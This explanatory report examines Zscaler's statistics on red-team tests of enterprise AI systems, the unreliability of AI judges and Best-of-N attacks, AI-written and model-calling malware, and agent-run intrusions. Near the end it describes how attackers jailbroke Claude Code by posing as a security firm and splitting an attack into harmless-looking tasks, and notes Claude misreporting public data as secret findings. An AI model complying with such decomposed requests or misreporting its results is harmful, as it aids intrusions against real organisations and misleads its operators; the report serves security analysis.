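| Success rate per attempt | Chance that one environment has a failure | Chance that all 25 do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 55% | Almost zero |
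| 0.05% | 98% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 99.97% | 99% |
| 1% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The 100% result is evidence that critical failures were more common than about one in 10,000 attempts, but it could have come from a rate of 0.1% or 40%. The failure rates for individual probes are much more informative.

The formula understates the chance that a system resists every attack, because many attacks are rewordings of one another and a system that resists one version may resist them all. If the 95 pairs are separate systems, each received only about 2,100 completed attempts. At a 0.1% success rate, each system would then have an 88% chance of failing, and all 95 would be very unlikely to fail. A 0.3% rate would raise the chance that all 95 fail to about 84%.

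Zscaler says critical vulnerabilities are "universal traits of enterprise AI systems today". Twenty-five environments are too few to establish that, even if Zscaler had picked them at random. If 11% of companies had AI systems that could pass the test, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them about one time in 20.

### How far to trust the automated verdicts

If the testing software mistakenly rejects an acceptable reply, the reply still counts as a failure. Suppose an AI system gives 8,000 acceptable replies and the software wrongly fails one in 1,000. The system would have about eight failures, and the chance of it having none is only 0.03%. One such error in a critical probe would be enough to count the system toward Zscaler's 100% figure.

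Recent research suggests that such errors can be common. Reading thousands of replies by hand is expensive, so testers often have another AI model decide whether an attack worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study by researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, compared these AI judges with people:

1. The researchers used five attack methods to try to get harmful content out of four openly available models.
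2. An AI judge picked out the replies it considered harmful.
3. People read 6,642 of those replies and rated them from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.
4. Four other AI judges assessed the replies, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the human ratings.

On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip, partly because attacks can produce garbled or unusual replies, unlike those developers use to train and check the judges.

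The study also found that repeated attempts inflate success rates. One of the five methods, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. Each extra reply gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm, so a method can appear to succeed when it hasn't. Zscaler made thousands of attempts per environment, so a count of systems that failed at least once has the same problem.

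The researchers correct a success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful. Their paper gives contradictory figures for that share, 78% in its percentages and 22% based on the counts beside them. Zscaler's 33% for privacy violations would fall to 26% with the first figure and 7% with the second.

These corrections are only illustrations, because the researchers did not test Zscaler's tool. Their sample also left out replies that the first judge rated safe, including plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Some of Zscaler's probes are simpler to score, too, because software can check whether a web address exists more reliably than it can decide whether a paragraph is dangerous.

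Attackers can also manipulate AI judges directly, and *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance depends heavily on its underlying model and the wording of its instructions. Zscaler doesn't disclose the model or instructions its tool uses, or how often the tool's verdicts agree with human ones.

### Do the simplest attacks work best?

Zscaler concludes that "simplicity wins" because AI systems failed most often against one-shot (single-message) attacks, 60% of the time. Failure rates for the other seven strategies ranged from 10% to 52%. The chart gives the same sample size, 135,443, for all eight strategies. That would add up to more than a million attacks, nearly five times the total, so most of the sample sizes must be wrong.

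"One-shot with retry" ranked lower than plain one-shot, even though a second try should never make an attack less likely to succeed. This is probably because the software used different strategies for different probes. For instance, a factual question needs only one message, while an attempt to extract a secret may need a long conversation. One-shot attacks may have scored highest because they had the easiest goals.

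In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft warn against this sort of comparison. They argue that an attack success rate estimates an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which goals the attacks pursue, and conditions such as the information the attacker has. Comparing rates that differ in these respects is like comparing two-year survival with a new drug to three-year survival with an old one.

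Their argument also applies to Zscaler's table of probes. The failure rates of 49% for bias and 33% for privacy use different definitions of failure, so they don't show that AI systems protect privacy better than they avoid bias. The bias prompts may have been harder, or the judge may have been stricter.

### What the 16 minutes measure

The time to a first failure depends on how fast the testing tool sends its attacks. If an AI system has a critical failure in 1% of test cases, there is an even chance that the first will come within 69 cases. Running that many takes about 14 minutes at 5 cases a minute, and just over one minute at 60. The customer sets the maximum speed and decides whether the tool may send several requests at once, so the same system could get very different times.

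The order of the probes affects the time to first failure just as much. Suppose the system passes all 400 test cases in the first probe, and the bias probe comes second. At 25 cases a minute, the first failure would come after about 16 minutes. If the bias probe ran first, the system would probably fail within seconds. The one-second record may mean only that a chatbot failed its first test case.

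The 16-minute median suggests that Zscaler's definition of "critical" excluded many failures. A system that fails 30% of test cases has less than a 3% chance of passing the first ten, so if every failure counted as critical, most systems would have failed almost at once unless the scans were very slow. At one test case every ten seconds, that median would correspond to a critical failure rate of about 0.7%, far below the rates in the table of probes.

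The median is harder to reconcile with the claim that 72% of enterprises failed "the very first test". If a test is a single message, most enterprises failed within seconds, so the median should be seconds too. The figures fit better if a test is a "test run", the manual's term for a batch of probes. Zscaler (2026) says in another brochure that one assessment can simulate thousands of attacks. Palo Alto Networks' *Start a Scan* likewise defines a scan as one complete assessment of an AI system.

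On that reading, 28% of enterprises completed their first test run without a critical failure. Zscaler's comment that most organisations "fail immediately" would be misleading, since a run may last hours. The two figures might cover different groups, because Zscaler counts systems for the median and enterprises for the 72%.

The measured time also excludes work that a real attacker would have to do. The customer gives the tool access to the AI system before the test begins, but an outsider would first have to reach an internal assistant, perhaps with a stolen password or a malicious email. The 16-minute figure therefore doesn't measure how quickly intruders take over a company's network.

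Zscaler could resolve most of these uncertainties by publishing a few details:

- **Severity:** the rule for calling a failure critical, and the number of critical failures for each probe.
- **Accuracy:** how often people agreed with the software's verdicts, and how many verdicts customers overturned.
- **Selection:** how it chose the systems, and how many were already in use.
- **Units:** what it means by an environment, a test and a pair.
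- **Timing:** how fast the scans ran, in what order, and when the clock started.

### The case for Zscaler's conclusion

An attacker may need only one success. If an assistant reveals one of a company's contracts, it matters little that it refused the previous 7,999 requests. For failures of this kind, it makes sense to measure whether a system ever fails, and the high number of attempts is a strength of the test. A determined attacker could also automate thousands of attempts, although a company that monitors its assistant might notice and cut off access.

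This argument doesn't work for most of the probes at the top of Zscaler's table. One off-topic reply in 8,000 does a company almost no harm, so how often such failures happen matters more than whether one ever does. Bias is in between. A single offensive reply from a public chatbot can embarrass the company, but consistent prejudice in a tool that screens job applicants is much worse.

Even if half of the failures in Zscaler's phishing and manipulation probes were false alarms, AI systems would still have failed about 15% of the phishing tests and 22% of the manipulation tests. A company could hardly accept a customer-service chatbot that failed this often, and fixing it before launch would be worth the cost of a scan.

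Other tests support the view that AI defences are brittle. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people confirmed that at least 1,437 replies were harmful, so the attacks got past the models' safeguards many times, though the judges exaggerated how often. Those models lacked the extra filters that a company might add. The EchoLeak and SearchLeak attacks are closer to company use, because researchers got past Microsoft's defences in a business product that many companies rely on.

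In these attacks, the researchers were looking for one route that worked and did not test a sample of systems, so the results don't provide a failure rate to compare with Zscaler's. They do make it easy to believe Zscaler's claim that "no AI system is safe by default" and to accept its advice that companies should test their own. That advice would be sound even if a few of the 25 environments had passed.

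## Malware written with AI

Attackers can use AI to write malware that runs without it, or build malware that queries an AI model while running on the victim's device. Google or another provider can cut off malware that depends on its model, but it can't recall code that an attacker has already finished.

AI agents can also carry out much of a break-in themselves. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports one system that attacked known software flaws without human input, which matters mostly for how fast attacks can happen. Zscaler's two malware case studies describe simpler attacks, carried out by people using code that an AI tool had probably helped them write.

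### How Sheet Attack worked

Sheet Attack is an espionage campaign against Indian government bodies. Zscaler's AI report covers it in one page, and Chang and Singh (2026), in *APT Attacks Target Indian Government Using SHEETCREEP, FIREPOWER, and MAILCREEP*, gave the technical details on the same day. The main tool in the report's account is SHEETCREEP, a backdoor, which is a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a computer. An attack went roughly like this:

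1. An official received a PDF showing an unreadable document and a large button for downloading the full text.
2. The button led to the attackers' website. The site sent a ZIP file to Windows computers in India and an error message to everyone else, which made it harder for researchers abroad to get a copy.
3. The ZIP file contained a shortcut and a program disguised as a picture. When the official opened the shortcut, it installed SHEETCREEP.
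4. SHEETCREEP logged in to a Google Sheets workbook that the attackers controlled and added a new sheet for this victim.
5. An attacker entered a command in column A. SHEETCREEP checked the sheet every three seconds, ran any new command on the official's computer, and wrote the result in column B.

The attackers used the Google Sheets workbook for command and control, which means sending orders to malware and receiving results. Malware often contacts a server that the attacker rents, and defenders can block that server's address. Blocking Google Sheets would also stop staff from using it, and the malware's traffic looks much like theirs.

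Using a spreadsheet as a control channel doesn't depend on AI. Google shut down another espionage group's use of Google Sheets for this purpose, and it describes hiding in cloud services as a common tactic. Public tools for setting up such a channel also already existed.

The attackers had several other tools. A backdoor called FIREPOWER received commands from a Google database, and MAILCREEP received them through emails in a mailbox the attackers controlled. Another program copied victims' documents to a private account on GitHub, a site for storing code.

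Chang and Singh think the attackers were either a new group linked to Pakistan or part of APT36, which has long attacked the Indian government. They have only "medium confidence" in this, although activity logs pointed to the Karachi time zone. The AI report links the campaign to attackers based in Pakistan without mentioning the uncertainty.

Sheet Attack is poor evidence that companies' use of AI has enlarged their attack surface. The targets were mostly government bodies, and the attack would have worked just as well on an office that had never used AI.

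### Signs that AI wrote the code

Zscaler bases its case for AI authorship on the style of the code. SHEETCREEP's error messages contain emojis, such as a red cross before a warning about a missing setting. FIREPOWER has long explanatory comments, some with arrow symbols that are awkward to type on a normal keyboard.

Desai told ITPro that comments reveal when malware was made with AI, but only some programs still contain their comments when they reach victims. FIREPOWER is a script, so victims' computers receive its full text, including the comments. SHEETCREEP is compiled, which removes comments, so Chang and Singh relied on the text it displays, where they found the emojis.

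Two of FIREPOWER's comments seem more revealing than the emojis. One labels a change "SINGLE FIX" and another refers to an "option A". They read like parts of a chatbot's reply to someone who had asked for a fix, though Chang and Singh don't make this argument.

FIREPOWER also contains the misspelling "extention", which Chang and Singh take as a sign that a person did some of the work. That is reasonable, since AI models rarely misspell common words. But a model may copy a misspelling from the user's request or from older code, so the mistake doesn't show which lines a person wrote.

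Emojis can be good evidence of AI authorship when they are present and weak evidence against it when they are absent. Suppose AI wrote 200 of 1,000 malware samples, and emojis appear in 30% of those and 2% of the rest:

- 60 AI-written samples and 16 others would have emojis, so a sample with emojis would have a 79% chance of being AI-written.
- 140 AI-written samples would have no emojis, and researchers who relied on this sign would miss them.

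These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have published the real ones. An attacker can delete the emojis in seconds, so this method mostly catches careless attackers. Any count of AI-written malware based on style could therefore be far too low, or too high if human programmers use emojis more often than researchers assume.

Other evidence is stronger. *APT36*, a March 2026 Bitdefender study by Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues, examined SHEETCREEP and a larger collection of related malware. It found data in the attackers' projects that pointed to code editors with built-in AI. Trend Micro, which like Bitdefender is a security company, obtained 200 logs of a Russian-speaking attacker's sessions with Google's Gemini. The logs show directly what the attacker asked for and received.

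Bitdefender's findings make it very likely that the attackers behind Sheet Attack used AI to write code. The findings don't show how much of SHEETCREEP the AI wrote or how much time it saved.

### Was it "AI-powered"?

SHEETCREEP, the backdoor in Desai's Google Sheets example, fetches a command, runs it and reports the result, as backdoors did before chatbots existed. Zscaler's analysis describes no AI model in the malware and no contact with one, although ITPro calls it "AI-powered", which could suggest that it makes its own decisions.

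Chang and Singh watched the attackers' spreadsheets and saw repeated commands, often with typing errors, which showed that a person was typing them. Schipor and colleagues found similar mistakes and concluded that the hacking "remains a manual effort", even though AI had sped up the production of malware.

The attackers also worked at human speed. SHEETCREEP checked for commands every three seconds, but Desai told ITPro that the sheet changed "every few minutes". In Zscaler's press release, Desai describes AI as "a primary vector for autonomous, machine-speed attacks". Sheet Attack doesn't support that description. "AI-written" would have been a more accurate label than "AI-powered".

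### North Korean job fraud

Zscaler's other malware case study covers North Korean attackers who use job interviews to get into companies. It describes two kinds of fraud as one chain of events. In the first, North Koreans apply for technical jobs under false identities. In the second, attackers persuade engineers, often at cryptocurrency firms, to install software packages that the attackers have tampered with.

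AI helped with the false identities in several ways:

- **Study guides:** One guide for technical interviews ran to more than 70 pages. Some answers began with "Certainly!" and still had a chatbot's formatting marks.
- **Photographs:** Applicants used AI to make their portraits look more professional or more Western, and to remove backgrounds that might show where they worked.
- **Voices and faces:** Their GitHub accounts held tools for changing a voice or swapping a face on video.

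The study guides are the most convincing evidence, because a person writing notes has little reason to begin an answer with "Certainly!" The voice and face tools are weaker evidence, because Zscaler found them in the applicants' accounts but only infers that the applicants used them to prepare for interviews or during the interviews themselves.

The tampered packages were for Node.js, a system for running programs written in JavaScript. After an engineer installed one, it ran further malicious code and prepared the computer for later theft. Zscaler thinks AI wrote some of the scripts because they had tidy layouts, polished error messages and emojis. This evidence is stylistic, as it was in Sheet Attack, and nothing like Bitdefender's editor data confirms it.

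AI seems to have helped more with the deception than with the malware. A good study guide might help a weak candidate pass an interview that would otherwise have exposed them, and an impostor who is hired gets a company login. Zscaler doesn't say how many applicants used these methods or how many were hired, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

Zscaler says that AI strengthened the attackers' operations in this case "without fundamentally changing attacker objectives or techniques". This fits the evidence well and matches Sophos' finding that AI mostly speeds up familiar attacks. It is also much more restrained than ITPro's phrase "potent new malware strains".

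### Trend Micro's copying experiment

ITPro cites research that Trend Micro published in September 2025 to support its account of AI-made malware. According to ITPro, attackers were "vibe coding" malware from security companies' published reports. Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI tool write it.

In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Flores, Huq and colleagues at Trend Micro describe an experiment in which they gave an AI coding tool the company's published analysis of an espionage group's malware and asked it to recreate similar functions. The tool's code resembled the original as far as the published description allowed, but someone with technical skill still had to turn it into working malware.

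ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports* reports that Robert McArdle, who leads research into future threats at Trend Micro, said criminals discuss vibe coding on their forums and some existing malware looks vibe coded. But he presents copying malware from published reports as a "what if" that led to the experiment, rather than something Trend Micro had caught attackers doing.

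If AI makes it easier to copy a group's malware from a published description, similar code becomes weaker evidence that the same group is responsible. Zscaler published a detailed description of SHEETCREEP in January 2026, so any later malware that resembles it could come from someone else.

### Malware that calls a model

HONESTCUE is a clearer candidate for the label "AI-powered", because it uses Google's Gemini model while it runs. According to the February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, HONESTCUE sends Gemini a fixed request for a short program, turns the reply into working code in the computer's memory, and uses that code to download and start another piece of malware.

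Security software can't match the code Gemini writes against a list of known malware, because that code doesn't exist until the attack is underway and never appears as a file on the disk. The request to Gemini also looks harmless because plenty of ordinary installers download a file and run it, so Gemini is unlikely to refuse it.

Relying on Gemini gives HONESTCUE a new weakness, because the malware stops working if Google disables its access. It could also fail if the code Gemini returns contains a mistake, since no programmer checks it before it runs.

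Google found no link between HONESTCUE and any group it was tracking. It suspected that one person or a small team with limited skills had made the malware and was probably still testing the idea. Google also said it had not seen government-backed attackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI. ITPro mentioned Google's warning about attackers who use Gemini to build malware but left out this qualification.

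By May, Google had a more developed example, an Android backdoor called PROMPTSPY that the security company ESET had discovered. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and Gemini returns where to tap or swipe. ESET's early account covered one use of this, which was to keep the malware pinned in the list of recent apps.

Phones arrange their menus differently, so a fixed list of taps might fail on an unfamiliar model, while a program that can interpret the screen may work better. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that PROMPTSPY receives its goal separately from its main instructions, which suggests that the developers also meant it for other tasks. Google disabled the attackers' accounts and other resources, and found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store.

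The May edition seems to confuse HONESTCUE with PROMPTFLUX. It says HONESTCUE queries Gemini for ways to disguise and modify its own code, but Google said in February that PROMPTFLUX used a model to update itself and that HONESTCUE did not. The February description is probably right, since it includes examples of HONESTCUE's requests.

### AI-written code in Google's reports

Google also found malware that used AI-written code as camouflage. Attackers with suspected links to Russia used two such programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain large amounts of code that does nothing useful. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. The extra code makes a program look more like an ordinary administrative tool, and attackers can use AI to produce almost any amount of it with little effort.

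Comments in CANFAIL label the blocks of code that are unused. These labels are better evidence of AI authorship than emojis. An attacker who adds decoy code to hide malicious code has no reason to label it, but an AI tool asked to write filler might well do so.

Google's most serious example was an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. Criminals planned to use it widely against a popular administration tool whose makers didn't know about the flaw. The exploit let an attacker with a valid password skip the second step of a login. Google warned the makers and may have stopped the attack before it began.

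Google has "high confidence" that AI helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The evidence that AI helped write the exploit is stronger, because the script included textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, which a human attacker would have little use for. The script's style doesn't show who found the flaw. For that, Google relies partly on the argument that AI models are good at spotting this sort of mistake in a program's logic.

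| Malware | What AI did | Main evidence | Reported use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHEETCREEP | Helped write the code | Emojis; AI editor data from related projects | Espionage against Indian government bodies |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Wrote decoy code | Comments in CANFAIL; repetitive code in LONGSTREAM | Attacks on Ukrainian organisations |
| HONESTCUE | Writes part of the malware as it runs | Requests to Gemini in the code | Probably still in testing |
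| PROMPTSPY | Chooses taps and swipes as it runs | Requests to Gemini in the code | No victim count from Google |

Researchers usually have to infer from the style of the code that malware was written with AI. They can be much more certain that AI is involved when malware calls a model, because the code contains the instructions for contacting it. However, there is clearer evidence of AI-written malware being used in real attacks than of malware that calls a model.

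### SHEETCREEP after January

According to a Bitdefender study by Schipor and colleagues, the attackers behind SHEETCREEP used AI to produce new malware variants almost daily, in languages that included Crystal, Nim, Zig, Rust and Go. The researchers call the results "vibeware" and consider most of them mediocre.

Some of the tools didn't work. One stole passwords from browsers but couldn't send them anywhere because its makers had left a placeholder in place of the server's address. Another was supposed to report whether an infected computer was still online, but it updated the "last seen" time whenever it checked, so it always reported that the computer was online.

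The attackers also kept using Havoc and Cobalt Strike, two established hacking frameworks written by people, apparently in case the newer malware failed. Most of the victims Bitdefender identified had several malicious programs on their computers at once.

In May 2026, *Analyzing SHEET#CREEP*, written by Sangwan, Gaikwad and Beardslee for the security company Securonix, described a newer version of the malware. The lure was now a document about a partnership between India and the United Arab Emirates, but the malware still read commands from column A and wrote results in column B.

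Each copy of the malware contained login details for the attackers' workbook. The Securonix researchers extracted them, logged in, and found 91 sheets, which they call "active victim tabs". Their own breakdown shows that most were not victims:

| Type of sheet | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Automated systems that test suspicious files | 28 |
| Security researchers' computers | 17 |
| Possible real targets | 17 |
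| Sheets with no data | 16 |
| Default sheet | 1 |
| Securonix's own test computer | 1 |

These rows add up to 80 rather than 91. The researchers first counted 79 sheets, so the breakdown may cover those plus their own computer and leave out sheets that appeared later. At most 17 of the sorted entries look like real targets, and Securonix has high confidence in only one.

The only apparent victim's computer was in Islamabad, which is puzzling because Securonix believes the attackers are aligned with Pakistan and interested in Indian diplomacy. Securonix calls Pakistan a common staging ground for APT36, so the computer may have belonged to the attackers. If so, Securonix has no confirmed victim.

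Securonix also says the attackers strengthened the malware by scrambling settings that earlier versions stored as readable text. But in January, Chang and Singh had already found settings encrypted with a stronger method than the one Securonix describes, so this change doesn't show that the new version was better.

Related campaigns continued through the summer. In August, the security company Acronis reported a more developed program that received commands through Google Sheets and another that showed signs of AI-assisted development, according to SC Media's *New PATCHCORD backdoor targets Afghan telecom and South Asian infrastructure* (2026). SC Media writes that Acronis linked them to APT36, while SecurityBrief Asia says Acronis did not definitively link them. In September, Zscaler's *Operation RapidRust* attributed four more new tools to APT36.

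### Does "potent" fit?

SHEETCREEP is a simple backdoor, so "potent" describes it poorly. Chang and Singh say it has "limited built-in functionality", its control channel resembles public tools, and it exposed the attackers' records to anyone who extracted the login details. Even a simple backdoor can do great harm, whether or not AI helped write it, because an attacker who can run commands on an official's computer can steal the documents on it.

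Attackers gained most clearly in volume and variety. Suppose a security product has a 70% chance of finding each of three mediocre backdoors on a computer. If those chances are independent, it finds all three only 34% of the time (0.7³), so the attacker keeps access in 66% of cases. With a single well-made backdoor that the product finds half the time, the attacker would keep access in only 50% of cases. The real advantage of using several backdoors is probably smaller, because finding one usually leads to a search for others.

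Schipor and colleagues are less consistent about how much varying the programming language helps attackers. They write that unusual languages "reset the detection baseline" for security products, but conclude that the strategy targets an outdated form of detection and amounts to a "technical regression". Bitdefender sells products that look for suspicious behaviour instead, so it has a reason to stress that newer methods still work. Both points can be true, since such malware would get past old security software more easily.

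AI probably lowered the attackers' costs too, but none of these studies measures the savings. Trend Micro reports one hint from the Gemini logs, which show that the attacker's whole control system fit into three text files totaling about 5 kilobytes. An attacker can rebuild a system that small soon after defenders shut it down.

AI-written malware is not always mediocre. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes a professional espionage group called SilkParasite that splits its malware into separate parts, which makes it harder to remove completely. Bitdefender also found signs of AI use in this malware, including leftover test functions and placeholder encryption keys. A skilled group can check and correct what the AI produces, so AI may help it manage complicated work that would otherwise take a larger team.

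The exploit Google reported is the strongest evidence that malware written with AI is "potent", because an attack on a previously unknown flaw can get past defences that would stop ordinary malware. But Google reported it in May, three months after ITPro's article. The evidence published by February supported a more modest claim, that AI was helping attackers produce more malware, in more varieties, and probably at lower cost.

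## Whether attacks have become faster

Zscaler's 16-minute median comes from tests of AI systems, but other security companies time real intrusions and compare the results from year to year. Their figures suggest that intruders became faster in 2025, but provide little evidence that AI caused most of the change.

"Faster" can refer to any of these intervals:

- From disclosure to exploitation: the time between a software maker announcing a flaw, usually by releasing a patch, and attackers using it.
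- From entry to spread: the time between an intruder's first access and the move to another computer on the same network. Security companies call this breakout time.
- From entry to theft: the time between first access and the moment data leaves the company.

The time attackers take to exploit a software flaw and the time they take to spread through a network can change independently. An attacker with a stolen password doesn't need a software flaw, and one who copies a database from an online service may never need to spread to other systems.

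### How quickly intruders spread and steal

Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks team that investigates break-ins, studied more than 750 serious incidents. In the fastest attacks, intruders went from entry to theft in 72 minutes, four times as fast as a year earlier, according to the study's press release, *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026). CrowdStrike, whose software watches customers' computers for intruders, publishes an average breakout time for criminal groups in its *2026 Global Threat Report*. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes medians in *M-Trends 2026*.

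| Source | Interval | Earlier figure | 2025 figure | Type of figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Palo Alto Networks | Entry to theft | About 4.8 hours (a year earlier) | 72 minutes | Fastest attacks |
| CrowdStrike | Entry to spread | 48 minutes (2024) | 29 minutes | Average |
| Mandiant | Entry to handover to a second criminal group | Over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds | Median |
| Mandiant | Entry to detection | 11 days (2024) | 14 days | Median |

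The 4.8 hours is 72 minutes multiplied by four. It is close to the figure in Unit 42's previous edition, where attackers took data within about five hours in a quarter of cases. "The fastest attacks" therefore probably means the fastest quarter, and most intruders took longer than 72 minutes. The median in the previous edition was about two days. The press release gives no new median, so it doesn't show whether the typical attack also sped up.

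CrowdStrike's average breakout time is better evidence for ITPro's claim that attack times are plunging, because it covers more than the quickest cases. It fell by 40%, from 48 minutes to 29, which CrowdStrike describes as a 65% increase in speed. The fastest case took 27 seconds, but that is a poor guide to what most companies face.

Mandiant's 22-second figure measures how soon one criminal group passes its access to another. Mandiant connects the drop in this time to closer cooperation, with the first group often installing the second group's malware itself. The victim's data may still be safe for days after the handoff.

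Better defence can also make attacks look faster. Suppose ten intruders each break into a company, and five need 2 hours to steal data while the other five need 72. If nobody stops them, the average time to theft is 37 hours. If defenders start removing intruders within a day, the slow five never steal anything, and the average drops to 2 hours although no attacker has sped up. But Mandiant's median time to detect an intruder rose in 2025, which counts against this explanation because it suggests defenders probably weren't removing slow attackers any sooner.

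### Why intruders sped up

Palo Alto Networks attributes the speed-up to AI and "advanced automation", but its press release doesn't compare attacks that used AI with attacks that didn't. The release also reports that attackers got in through identity-based techniques, such as stolen logins and tricking staff, in 65% of cases, and through software flaws in 22%. This may be a simpler explanation for the speed-up, since an intruder with an administrator's login can start copying files at once.

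Attacks through outside business software also rose 3.8-fold between 2022 and the latest study, to 23% of the total. These attacks often use stolen connector keys. One key may open a whole customer database, so the intruder can steal data sooner, without first spreading through the network and without using AI.

Attackers can use a chatbot to write more convincing phishing emails, so AI can play a part in breaches that begin with stolen logins. Still, Mandiant did not regard 2025 as the year breaches became the direct result of AI, and it traced most successful intrusions to ordinary human and system failures.

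Unit 42 published its results in February 2026, five months before the release of ARTEX, the AI attack tool that worried investigators most later in the year. ARTEX therefore can't have caused the improvement in attack times that these studies measured.

Google's cloud threat report for the first half of 2026 found that software flaws had overtaken stolen logins as a route into cloud systems, according to CX Today's *Google Cloud Uncovers First AI-Made Zero-Day Exploit, Putting CX in the Crosshairs*. Unit 42 also covers other systems, so its finding about stolen logins can also be right. For companies that rely on the cloud, the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation may matter more than breakout time.

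### From disclosure to exploitation

Mandiant's average time from a patch's release to the flaw's first exploitation was minus seven days in 2025, which means attackers began using flaws an average of a week before the patch came out. The average can be negative because it includes zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them. A few zero-days that went unnoticed for months could pull the average far below zero, so companies can't use it to estimate how much time they have to install a typical patch.

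Google's monthly counts of exploited zero-days rose in 2026. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports 22 for August, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of 8 per month in 2025. The August count could be a fluke, and the counts measure how many flaws attackers used rather than how quickly they used them.

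Markovic reports that disclosed flaws and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August. If so, the share of flaws with an exploit hardly changed, but security teams had almost twice as many urgent patches to install. A team that could keep up in January might have fallen behind by August even if attackers were no faster.

Many of the new exploits don't work. On 21 October developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Google found that most were useless and probably written by AI. The date of the first published exploit is therefore becoming a less reliable sign of when attacks are possible, and someone has to test each exploit.

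Faster exploitation hurts companies that patch promptly the most, because prompt patching used to protect them completely. Suppose attackers used to need 10 days to turn a patch into a working exploit, and AI cuts that to one day. A company that installs patches after 10 days goes from no exposure to nine days. A company that installs them after 30 days was already exposed for 20 days and is now exposed for 29, an increase of 45%.

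### The espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic gave the first detailed account of an attack run largely by AI agents in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, two months before Zscaler's report. It had detected the campaign in September and blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. By Anthropic's account, the work went roughly like this:

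1. People chose the targets and built a framework that connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools.
2. They told Claude that it was working for a security firm on a legitimate test, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.
3. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. A person decided whether to go ahead.
4. Claude collected logins and worked out what they opened. A person approved their use to get further into the network.
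5. Claude sorted the data it found by value, and a person made the final decision on what to take.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at four to six decision points per campaign. Most of the attacks failed. Anthropic wrote only that a small number succeeded, and the Wall Street Journal reported as many as four.

The percentage doesn't show how much faster the attackers worked. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the job takes a tenth as long. At 80%, it takes a fifth as long. Waiting for approvals could cancel much of that gain, since six approvals with an average delay of eight hours would add two days. Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers, because people had to check its results. These sometimes included logins that didn't work, or public information presented as a secret discovery.

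The first version of Anthropic's announcement also exaggerated the speed, describing thousands of requests per second. The company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Some security experts were sceptical. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, criticised Anthropic for not publishing technical traces of the attack, such as server addresses, that defenders could look for in their records. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than legitimate users do. Anthropic also didn't show how it had calculated the 80–90% figure, and had a commercial interest in the story, since it recommended Claude for defence in the same report.

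On the other hand, Anthropic could read the attackers' sessions, which few outside investigators can do, and publishing the story meant admitting that its safeguards had failed. The attacks of 2026 make Anthropic's main claim much easier to believe, though they can't confirm the percentage.

### A credential theft in under six hours

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said attackers were only beginning to take an interest in AI agents. In September, it reported a real intrusion in which a criminal used several agents to build and launch a mass theft of login details in less than six hours.

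Accounts of this case differ on how the attacker first got in. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* credits the agents with both compromising the cloud system and running the campaign. CyberInsider describes the attacker breaking into the cloud system and combining a coding chatbot with prepared instructions for the agents, so a human may have carried out the break-in. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that one cloud intrusion in Google's study began with an exposed access token, a digital key that works much like a password. If that was the same case, the agents may have played no part in the break-in.

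Six hours is impressive mainly because it includes planning and building the operation. A skilled criminal with a finished toolkit might launch one just as quickly, so the agents' advantage was in saving preparation time. Unit 42 and CrowdStrike would not capture any of this saving, because they measure from the attacker's first entry.

### ARTEX and similar tools

ARTEX is free red-teaming software that its developer released in July 2026. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a group of AI agents works out the commands and runs them. Attackers had begun to use it by August at the latest, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). By late October, Google had enough cases to publish advice on a whole class of such tools in *ARTEX and Friends* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026).

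Attackers also adopted older red-team tools such as Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, but Zorz (2026) writes in *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* that they adopted ARTEX much faster.

ARTEX runs on outside AI models. It can use Claude or OpenAI's models, but the FBI found that attackers mostly chose cheap versions of DeepSeek, which had no visible safeguards when the user presented the job as a security test. This makes ARTEX harder to shut down than malware that depends on Gemini, because an attacker who loses access to one model can switch to another.

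The FBI reports that some intrusions went from "initial targeting" to privileged access, such as an administrator's powers, in under three hours. This figure can't be compared with CrowdStrike's 29 minutes because the FBI measures from before the attacker has got in. It also covers only some of the intrusions, so it doesn't show how long most of them took.

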